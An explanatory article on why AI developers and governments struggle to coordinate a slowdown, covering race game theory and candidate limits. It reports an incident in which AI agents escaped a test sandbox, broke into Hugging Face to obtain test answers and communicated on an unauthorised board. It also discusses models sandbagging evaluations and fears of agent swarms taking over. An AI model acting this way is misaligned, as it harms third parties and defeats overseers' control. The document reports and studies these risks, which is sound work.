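# Coordination among AI developers and governments in high-risk domains, and proposals to concentrate safety talent

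## Why AI developers and governments find it hard to slow down alone

A small number of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and they compete for customers, investors and staff. Many of the people who run them now think that AI is improving faster than anyone can make it safe. One of them is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, who concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that spending more on safety was no longer enough and that companies had to slow the rate at which their models improve. Few developers will do that unless their rivals do it too. Coordination among AI developers is an attempt to solve this problem by having rivals accept the same limit at about the same time, through an agreement between companies, a national law or an arrangement between states.

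AI developers and governments face a collective-action problem, in which each party does better by not holding back, though all would be better off if all held back. Fishing is the usual example, since a crew that cuts its catch bears the whole loss while other crews take most of the fish it leaves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the same problem in AI, where everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a company or country that slows alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat.

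A company that slows down alone also has trouble proving it, because outsiders cannot see what it trains or how fast. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the companies therefore want neutral, government-backed oversight that can confirm a slowdown is real and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

### The parties and what each stands to lose

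A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the most capable level. The main American ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. Alberto argued in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate progress and that the others will struggle to catch them. If either holds a model back, it can expect customers to try the other's. Investors also have a stake. Axios tied roughly 40% of the stock market to expectations about AI.

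Companies sometimes pause on their own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company paused its model training after a security incident in July 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither describes a lasting slowdown.

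Amodei also thinks that competition can push companies towards safety, which he calls a "race to the top". For example, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He concedes that the effect is strongest when the careful company is in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. A company that follows this strategy therefore has a reason besides money not to fall behind.

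The Chinese developers, among them Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are some months back. Their best-known models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained model and run it. Estimates of the gap differ with the test:

- The UK government's AI Security Institute tested hacking skill and found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed American models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months.
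- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, also on hacking.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a wider range of skills, including software development, mathematics and natural science, and placed it about eight months behind.

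The British institute found that the gap had narrowed, while the American centre found that it had widened. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warned that the American centre probably has a political agenda, and cited an independent index on which the gap has held fairly steady. Still, all of these sources measure the gap in months, which matters a great deal for anyone who hopes to slow down alone.

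If a leading developer or country slows down alone while its rival keeps a steady pace, the most time it can gain before losing its lead is equal to the lead itself. If a leader that is eight months ahead stops completely, the rival draws level after eight months. If the leader instead halves its speed, the rival needs sixteen months to draw level, but the leader makes eight months' worth of its usual progress in that time, so it again gains only eight months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. On published estimates of its lead, the United States could not gain that much time by itself and stay ahead.

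This calculation is rough because it compares released models, and American companies keep stronger ones in-house. It also assumes that the rival's pace does not depend on the leader's, which is doubtful if the rival learns partly by copying. Amodei would prefer to lengthen the lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, and he supports limits on sales of advanced chips to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

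The American and Chinese governments have different reasons to distrust a slowdown. President Donald Trump rejected one after Amodei's September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounted. Earlier, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States could not afford to slow AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development". Beijing has grounds to suspect a limit that holds everyone in place, because it favors whoever is ahead, while Washington has grounds to fear that China would accept a limit and then ignore it.

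The American government can slow a single company. Nolan reported that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its abilities similar to those of the Anthropic models. These interventions had few public rules, and they held up particular products while leaving every other developer free to continue.

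Two smaller groups, outside evaluators and the companies' own researchers, also matter. The evaluators test models and check what companies report about them. Some are private, such as the research institute METR, and others belong to governments, such as the British institute and the American centre. They have no product to lose, but they depend on the companies for access. A researcher who stops work alone changes little, because colleagues carry on. This is partly why more than 1,200 company researchers signed a joint statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the means of slowing down.

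### The high-risk domains

A high-risk domain is an area where one failure or misuse of AI could cause mass harm. Two lists from 2026 show roughly which areas people in the industry and in government consider high-risk.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary commitment that Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed on 29 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies are to monitor their models for risks that include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure that the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The name follows an order Trump signed the same day telling federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their communications (law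 firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Outside the US government, "superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability.

The other, older list comes from a company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing of large models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research and development "that could accelerate these other risks".

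Both lists include cybersecurity and biology, but only the accord names chemical threats. The danger in cybersecurity is already real. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Amodei described biological weapons as a risk that "may soon follow".

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. It could result from misalignment, in which a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended, sometimes in ways that appear only once the system has more freedom to act. The accord's clause on unintended hacking addresses one form of misalignment.

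Automated AI research, also called recursive self-improvement, is the use of AI systems to develop their successors. Unlike the other domains, it is dangerous indirectly, because it shortens the time available for dealing with everything else. Amodei gave it as his first reason for wanting to slow down. By June 2026, Axios reported, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. This shows how far the process has gone, but it doesn't measure AI's share of the research, which also includes choosing what to build and judging the results. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord's list of risks does not include automated AI research, so the companies have promised the White House least on the domain that most worries Amodei.

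### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find the answers to the test. METR's investigators found that about 700 agents attacked over six days and about 1,200 traded messages on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

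Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and the damage was small, but the agents' conduct alarmed people. OpenAI (2026) described its models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal and willing to go to extreme lengths for it. Amodei argued that a group of agents with the same disposition and more skill could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

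That forecast is one man's judgement, and the test conditions weaken it somewhat. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests and left off the safeguards it uses in its products. A released model would have faced more obstacles. But nobody intended the escape, and Anthropic and Meta have disclosed less serious incidents in which their models reached beyond their test environments. In June, Anthropic had already called for a way to pause development worldwide. That was a minority position until the break-in made it common. The employee statement followed within days, and Amodei's proposal came in September.

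### Slowing down and stopping

Most of the proposals depend on distinguishing capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, from safety research, which aims to make them behave as intended and to prevent misuse or loss of control. The two overlap because people who study how advanced systems fail need advanced systems. Amodei used this to explain why he had thought a slowdown pointless in 2023. He wrote that trying to learn about the dangers from the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn enough from current models.

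Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. A pause is a temporary stop to some defined activity, such as training models above a set size. Amodei wants pacing but rejects a pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and partly because AI's benefits are so large.

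Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race anyway, he wrote, American developers should resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

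Even Lifland's pause would end if China refused to join. He and Amodei disagree more deeply about how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes a year or two, used well, would greatly reduce the danger. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Nobody can yet show which of them is right.

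### From diagnosis to an end date

The first step in relieving the pressure to race is to find out what kind of race it is, because parties that would stop if they trusted one another need different help from parties that would cheat anyway. The next step is to choose what to limit, such as the computing power used to train a model or the use of AI in AI research. The parties then have to agree, perhaps through conditional commitments, which bind each party only if enough others make and keep the same commitment.

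An agreement between competitors may be illegal, because competition law exists largely to stop rivals from jointly holding back. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. The parties must also be able to check on one another. As a first step, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Someone must also ensure that a party loses more than it gains by breaking the agreement. Finally, the parties need an exit condition, a stated test for loosening or ending the limit, or they will argue about when to do so.

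Another approach is to influence where researchers work, since capabilities and safety research both need able people. If enough researchers moved from capabilities to safety, or if one employer or country gathered most of them, the balance between the two kinds of work might change without any limits on models. Companies would still compete, because one that lost researchers to safety work would have a strong reason to hire more.

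## Working out what kind of race it is

A race between developers who would cheat even if they trusted one another looks much like a race between developers who only distrust one another, at least to outsiders. An example from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows the difference.

### One table, two games

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between pacing and racing without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the value of each outcome to A, and B's values follow the same pattern.

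| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3 | 0 |
| **A races** | 4 | 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 for pacing and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets 0 for pacing and 1 for racing. Racing gives A one point more in either case, and B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by pacing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, to which Axios compared the AI companies' position. Trust does not solve it, because A would do better by racing even if it were certain that B would pace.

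Now suppose a developer that wins through carelessness also suffers the catastrophe it causes, so racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4. If A expects B to pace, pacing is now better, by 3 to 2. If A expects B to race, racing is still better, by 1 to 0. If A thinks B will pace with probability p, pacing is worth 3p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Pacing is therefore better when p is above one half.

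This changed game is a trust game. It has two Nash equilibria, or outcomes in which neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. In one both pace, and in the other both race. The prisoner's dilemma has only the second. The worse a developer that races alone fares, the less trust pacing requires. If racing alone is worth 2.5, A must be more than two-thirds sure that B will pace, and if it is worth 1, anything above a third is enough. If racing together were also worse than being left behind, say −1, pacing would be the best choice whatever the other developer did, and they would need no agreement.

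In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, for example by using detection and penalties to lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to below the 3 that each developer gets from mutual restraint. The trust game doesn't require this, because each developer only needs good reason to expect restraint from the other.

### What makes cooperation easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names five factors that help AI companies cooperate, and each corresponds to a number in the example. High trust raises p. Shared upside, a bigger gain when everyone cooperates, raises the 3. Low exposure means a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't, which raises the 0. Low advantage means a company gains little by exploiting the others' restraint, which lowers the 4. Shared downside, a bigger loss when nobody cooperates,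 lowers the 1.

These factors are not interchangeable. A prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game only if the 3 exceeds the 4, which requires more shared upside or less advantage. If people come to see a mutual race as a disaster worth −1 but still think a lone winner would get 4, each developer wants to race if the other paces and to pace if the other races. Game theorists call this chicken, and whoever commits to racing first does better. Warning people about the dangers of a mutual race is therefore not enough to create a trust game if they still believe a lone winner would be fine.

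Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, also asked why drug companies do not skimp on safety, given how much they gain from being first. They thought the most plausible answer was that regulation, liability and market pressure penalize drug companies for their failures. All three are weaker for AI companies, partly because customers cannot judge how safe a model is and partly because much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it. OpenAI's summary of the paper cited Risk Salon, a series of events where fraud and compliance staff from different companies share what they have learned, as a modest example of shared upside.

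Askell and colleagues conceded that being first may not be worth much. Companies that arrive later can learn from the leader's research and wait for clearer rules, and in some markets they do better. If AI is such a market, a company that races while others hold back gains less than is usually assumed. They deliberately analysed the more pessimistic case, in which being first is a large advantage.

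### How a close race wears down safety

The 2-by-2 example treats carelessness as all or nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets it vary. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

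Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the best team leads the second by Δ. The second team can win only by setting its safety level more than Δ below the leader's level s, which gives it at most an s − Δ chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team, where e is the enmity between teams. Undercutting is therefore worthwhile only if s is above Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety level at Δ/e. With maximum enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

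Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2, which means that capability counts for fairly more than cutting corners does.

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, e = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

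More enmity between teams raises the risk, and so do more teams in most conditions. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Extra teams can then reduce the danger, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities also raises the risk. A team that knows nothing about its position has a moderate reason to be careful, while one that knows it is weak, or that a rival is right behind it, has a strong reason to take chances. They suggested merging teams, building trust between them and, in some situations, keeping what each team knows about its own progress secret.

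That last suggestion is hard to reconcile with any agreement that depends on openness. But these teams make a single choice and never see the result of anyone else's, whereas real developers watch one another for years. The teams can therefore use information only to judge how much pressure they face from rivals.

### When developers can react to each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In that paper, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, model two firms that see each other's progress and respond. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill up to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, slower than full speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes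 possible only once the more capable firm moves ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

What the firms do depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens them when they race. There are two thresholds:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they are better off racing together than pacing together.
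- If it is above (1 − g)α, endless racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.
- Between the thresholds, both racing and pacing are stable, and both firms would prefer pacing.

The factor 1 − g is the extra speed that racing gives. When both firms speed up, part of each one's gain cancels out, leaving α − β. A firm that slows alone gives up the full α, so it will slow only if the danger is greater. Fudenberg and Koh worked through an example with thresholds of 0.5 and 1 and a hazard of 0.9, in which a firm with a small lead faces a rival that never slows. For each unit of the leader's present profit, racing straight away is worth 0.3448 and slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396. So the leader races, although both firms would be better off pacing, which makes this a version of the trust game played over time.

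Secrecy can turn the race into a prisoner's dilemma. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a model, the firm can build a lead before its rival notices. When the wait is long enough, a firm does better by cheating than by pacing itself, unless the hazard is so high that no lead justifies the risk. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for embedded evaluators, who would let each firm know about the other's progress before release. This is compatible with the 2013 conclusion that teams become careless when they know a rival is close, because the evaluators would deter cheating by letting a rival notice it quickly.

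Faster information can still do harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that stop for good instead of slowing down, and that suspect their rival of being a fanatic who will never stop. If news of a stop travels slowly, racing until disaster strikes can be self-enforcing. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because a sensible rival will soon follow. But it also makes it more attractive to keep racing while waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. In one worked example, a firm puts the chance that its rival is sensible at about 8%. Speeding up the news first destroys a plan to stop together, and only much faster news makes stopping first worthwhile. An inspection scheme that improves information only somewhat could therefore leave developers worse off than either poor or very good information would.

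### Which game the developers are in

Some company leaders talk as if they were in a trust game. According to Fudenberg and Koh, an interviewer in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These answers are weak evidence of a trust game, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma also wants everyone else to pause and loses nothing by saying it would join them.

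Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked the same question about two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. They assumed that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and varied the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and the uncertainty over what it takes to build superintelligence. Both states pause voluntarily if the cost of losing control is high enough, and both race if it is low, especially when they are nearly level. In between, they may face a trust game, or an uneven situation in which the leader prefers to pause but the laggard sees a small chance of overtaking and races.

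They found that a pause is more stable when the prize for winning is smaller and when there is some doubt about whether anyone can win the race. They thought the room for a pause was limited in May 2026 but growing, as fear of losing control spread. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Their 15% figure is also a judgement drawn from surveys of AI researchers, and governments may not share it.

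Fear of falling behind can influence people's choices more than the danger itself. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development immediately brought faster progress and more money, but it built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment. The researchers traced unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, rather than to appetite for risk alone. Because the risk fell only on the person who took it, the experiment cannot show how people act when a careless winner endangers everyone.

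### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) objected to the assumption that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. They argued that it is not in a country's own interest to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. Their reasons were that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, brings smaller benefits than its supporters expect and makes the other side more likely to race.

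*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) develops the argument further by setting out three dangers. The first is that the United States might lose the race. The second is that the race might start a war. AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side could misjudge the other's strength. A state that feared a rival's sudden leap might strike first, or hand nuclear decisions to machines to save time. Tension over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, adds to this danger. The third is that both countries lose control of AI altogether, because a race leaves less time for safety research and rewards whoever skips it.

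Rendall and colleagues also doubted that China is racing towards superintelligence. They saw none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they quoted the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who said the idea of a race came almost entirely from people linked to the United States. If they are right, talk of a race could bring one about, because each side would think the other less likely to hold back. They recommended sharing safety research even without an agreement, since no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. The United States similarly told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

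The evidence about China is the weakest part of this case. It rests on what China says and does in public, and a country that is some months behind has good reason to play down its ambitions.

### The case for racing

Supporters of racing start from the value of a lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead and use the time for safety. The 2013 model partly supports him, because its leader can take exactly as much care as its lead allows. Rendall and colleagues replied that his plan requires China to stay passive while it falls behind, and an American government that cares enough about safety to use the lead for it. They saw little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. The plan also provides no more time than the lead itself, which published estimates put at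 months.

Supporters also say that rivals will not stop. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Its example was Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to build superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The plan shows that at least one large Chinese company wants to be in the race, but not what the Chinese government would do if the United States offered a real limit. If China's other large companies also want to race, an American pause without China would lead to the outcome in the worst cell of the table.

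The most pessimistic argument about agreements comes from Dasdan (2025). *The Tragedy of Productivity* listed five conditions that together make a failure to coordinate very hard to escape. There are several independent actors, each faces a choice that can harm the others, each always gains more by going ahead than by holding back, all would gain if all held back, and something makes enforcement difficult. Dasdan argued that AI meets all five conditions and is harder to control than nuclear weapons, because the same AI has civilian and military uses, outsiders can hardly check what a developer is doing, newcomers can enter cheaply, and economic and military pressures push in the same direction. He pointed to the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on controlling such weapons.

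His points about verification and dual use are serious, and any agreement has to answer them, but his overall argument is less decisive than it looks. One of the five conditions is that racing is always a developer's best choice. Anyone who thinks the developers are in a trust game will reject that condition, and the conclusion with it. The drone war is a poor test, because neither side feared that its own drones would destroy it. Entry at the frontier is also expensive, and a handful of companies do most of the work there. Dasdan argued that repeated dealings cannot sustain cooperation in AI because the developers are not patient enough and cannot observe one another. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that both obstacles are matters of degree, and that better monitoring would reduce the second.

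### What the models leave out

All these models use payoffs that the modelers chose. Nobody has measured the hazard of racing or the value of a lead, so it is unknown which side of Fudenberg and Koh's thresholds the real companies are on. Where two outcomes are stable, the mathematics does not determine which will occur. Most of the models have only two players. The 2013 model has a finish line, whereas Askell and colleagues thought AI might be an endless race in which companies compete to stay ahead.

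*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes that safety knowledge grows at the same rate whatever the firms do. In reality, the rate depends on their choices. If researchers need more capable models to learn how such models fail, as Amodei believed in 2023, slowing down also delays safety work. If a slowdown instead frees people and computers for safety work, it is worth more than the paper's model implies.

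A further assumption is that everyone agrees about the danger. Suppose that A thinks a careless winner would suffer too, and so puts the value of racing alone at 2, while B thinks the danger is exaggerated and puts it at 4. B will race whatever A does. A knows this and races too, although it would gladly have paced if B had, because racing alongside B is worth 1 to it and pacing alone is worth 0. Amodei and Trump disagree in roughly this way. A promise from A can't fix this, but evidence that changes B's mind might. According to Axios, Altman had been a leading advocate of faster AI development, but began to say that it might have to slow after his company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

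## Choosing what to limit and what sets the limit off

In game-theory models, a developer either paces or races. Real developers would first have to agree on what to limit. Many limits also need a trigger, the event or measurement that brings them into force. If the parties choose the limit or the trigger badly, a company can comply with the agreement and still race.

The table applies five possible rules to an imagined model, M, to show how much the choice of rule matters. Its developer trained M with 8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations and finished seven months after the previous model. M is little help to someone making a biological weapon, but it can break into well-defended computer networks. The developer has not released M, but staff have used it to write code and run experiments for the next model since the day training ended.

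| What the agreement limits | Example of a rule | Does M break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No training run above 10^26 operations | No |
| Tested capabilities | No further work on a model with dangerous skill in biology or hacking | Yes, because of hacking |
| Automated AI research | Only models at least nine months old may do AI research | Yes |
| Release | No public release before outside testing | No |
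| Time between generations | At least six months between models | No |

Three of the five rules do not restrict M, although it is good at hacking and is already helping to build its successor. The two that do are hard to check, because someone inside the company has to test the model or see how staff use it.

### Training compute

Compute is the easiest of these quantities to count, and lawmakers have already used it. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a former American executive order set a reporting threshold at 10^26. Crossing either threshold gave a developer extra duties but did not prohibit the training. A compute ceiling would let a company know before it starts whether a planned run is legal.

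*The Closing Window* (2026) sets out such a ceiling, based on a draft international agreement with its own numerical thresholds. States would ban training above a set amount of compute and monitor chips to enforce the ban. They would also restrict some research, including work on general-purpose capabilities and on training a model across many separate sites. A compute limit needs these research restrictions because better methods produce more capable models with the same compute. If researchers halved the compute needed for a given skill every year, then after three years a fixed ceiling would allow a model that once would have needed eight times as much compute. A company could also stay under the ceiling by training its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

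A training limit also does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. The plan in *The Closing Window* would then require monitoring inference (running a trained model), which the paper concedes might be prohibitively difficult.

Another option is to limit how a company divides its compute. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) gives an example in which companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities research. A company could get around this by having a customer generate training data and send it back, so the project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. It would also require companies to publish their safety results and most of the code behind them. A company that labeled capabilities research as safety research would then bear the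 full cost and share the benefit with its rivals. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid leaking them, which would make the experiments less useful. The project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the publication rules worked.

### Tested capabilities

A limit on tested capabilities targets the danger itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have policies that require stronger safeguards for certain capabilities. The companies largely wrote these thresholds themselves, as Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) objected in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, and can therefore change them.

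Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level, including detailed warning-sign tests, by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without those tests. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy and that the current one did contain general thresholds for the fourth level. An agreement between rivals could not work if each party were free to revise its own thresholds.

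Companies also word their thresholds differently, which makes them hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) converts the companies' hacking thresholds into one unit, the extra harm expected per year under different release conditions. By that measure, M would be much less dangerous kept inside the company than sold to the public. The paper's method is more developed than its figures, which are illustrative guesses.

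A company can also cheat on the tests by training a model to do badly on them. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested skill to see what it can really do, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs of the cheating.

### Automated AI research

An agreement to limit automated AI research could measure how much AI speeds up progress, or it could restrict which models researchers use. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a procedure for measuring the speedup, in which the assessor quantifies AI progress, estimates the usual trend and then checks whether a new model departs from it.

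METR's study of Anthropic, published in November 2026, suggests how imprecise a trigger based on the pace of AI progress would be. As Globaia summarised it, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. If an agreement had set its trigger at 1.5 times, nobody could have been sure whether Anthropic had crossed it. People also disagree about what caused the speed-up. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, mentions sceptics who pointed to Anthropic's fast-growing spending on compute and to the amount of data the company had removed from the public report. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation.

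Restricting which models companies can use avoids this measurement. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies should use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule slows progress most when each generation is much better than the last, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose it. The rule also delays the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. But an auditor has to decide what counts as AI research, and exceptions for safety work would give companies a way around the rule.

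Anthropic has adopted a much weaker version. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, criticised the rule for exempting safety, security and alignment work and letting Anthropic decide which work qualifies. That is a fair criticism of the rule as a commitment to others. Even if Anthropic interprets the exemption strictly, another developer with the same rule could go on using its new model for almost everything after two weeks.

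Hyperdimensional supports laws to stop AI from controlling the development of its successors with little human oversight. It warns against treating every use of AI in AI research as dangerous, since the practice is old. A rule that made this distinction would do less damage to ordinary research, but a company could easily satisfy it on paper by having a person approve each step without understanding it.

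### Release and the time between generations

Outsiders can see a release, which makes it the easiest event to regulate. A limit on release keeps dangerous skills from the public, but a company can still build and use the model. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down* reported that Elon Musk responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. An agreement on those terms would allow everything that M's developer is doing. It would not have prevented the July break-in either, because the agents involved escaped from a test.

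The effect of testing before release also depends on the tester's powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposed framework under which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test models before release but could not block them. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed center would delay releases very little.

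A minimum time between generations looks even simpler because it requires only checking dates. Anthropic delayed the first large stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. An embedded evaluator could check both dates.

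The more serious weakness is that a waiting period does not limit the size of the next step. A company can spend the wait improving its methods, collecting training data and installing chips, then train a much larger model when it ends. The AI Futures Project sees a similar problem with its simplest option, a pause in which companies use all their compute to serve customers. The companies could prepare training data in advance, and their staff could keep finding more efficient ways to run models.

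### Pausing when a model fails a test

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed that one company's failed test should stop its rivals too. Their scheme, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has five steps:

1. A developer or outside auditor tests the most capable models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, meaning that it shows such a capability, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and publishes no related research.
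3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, and adds safeguards.
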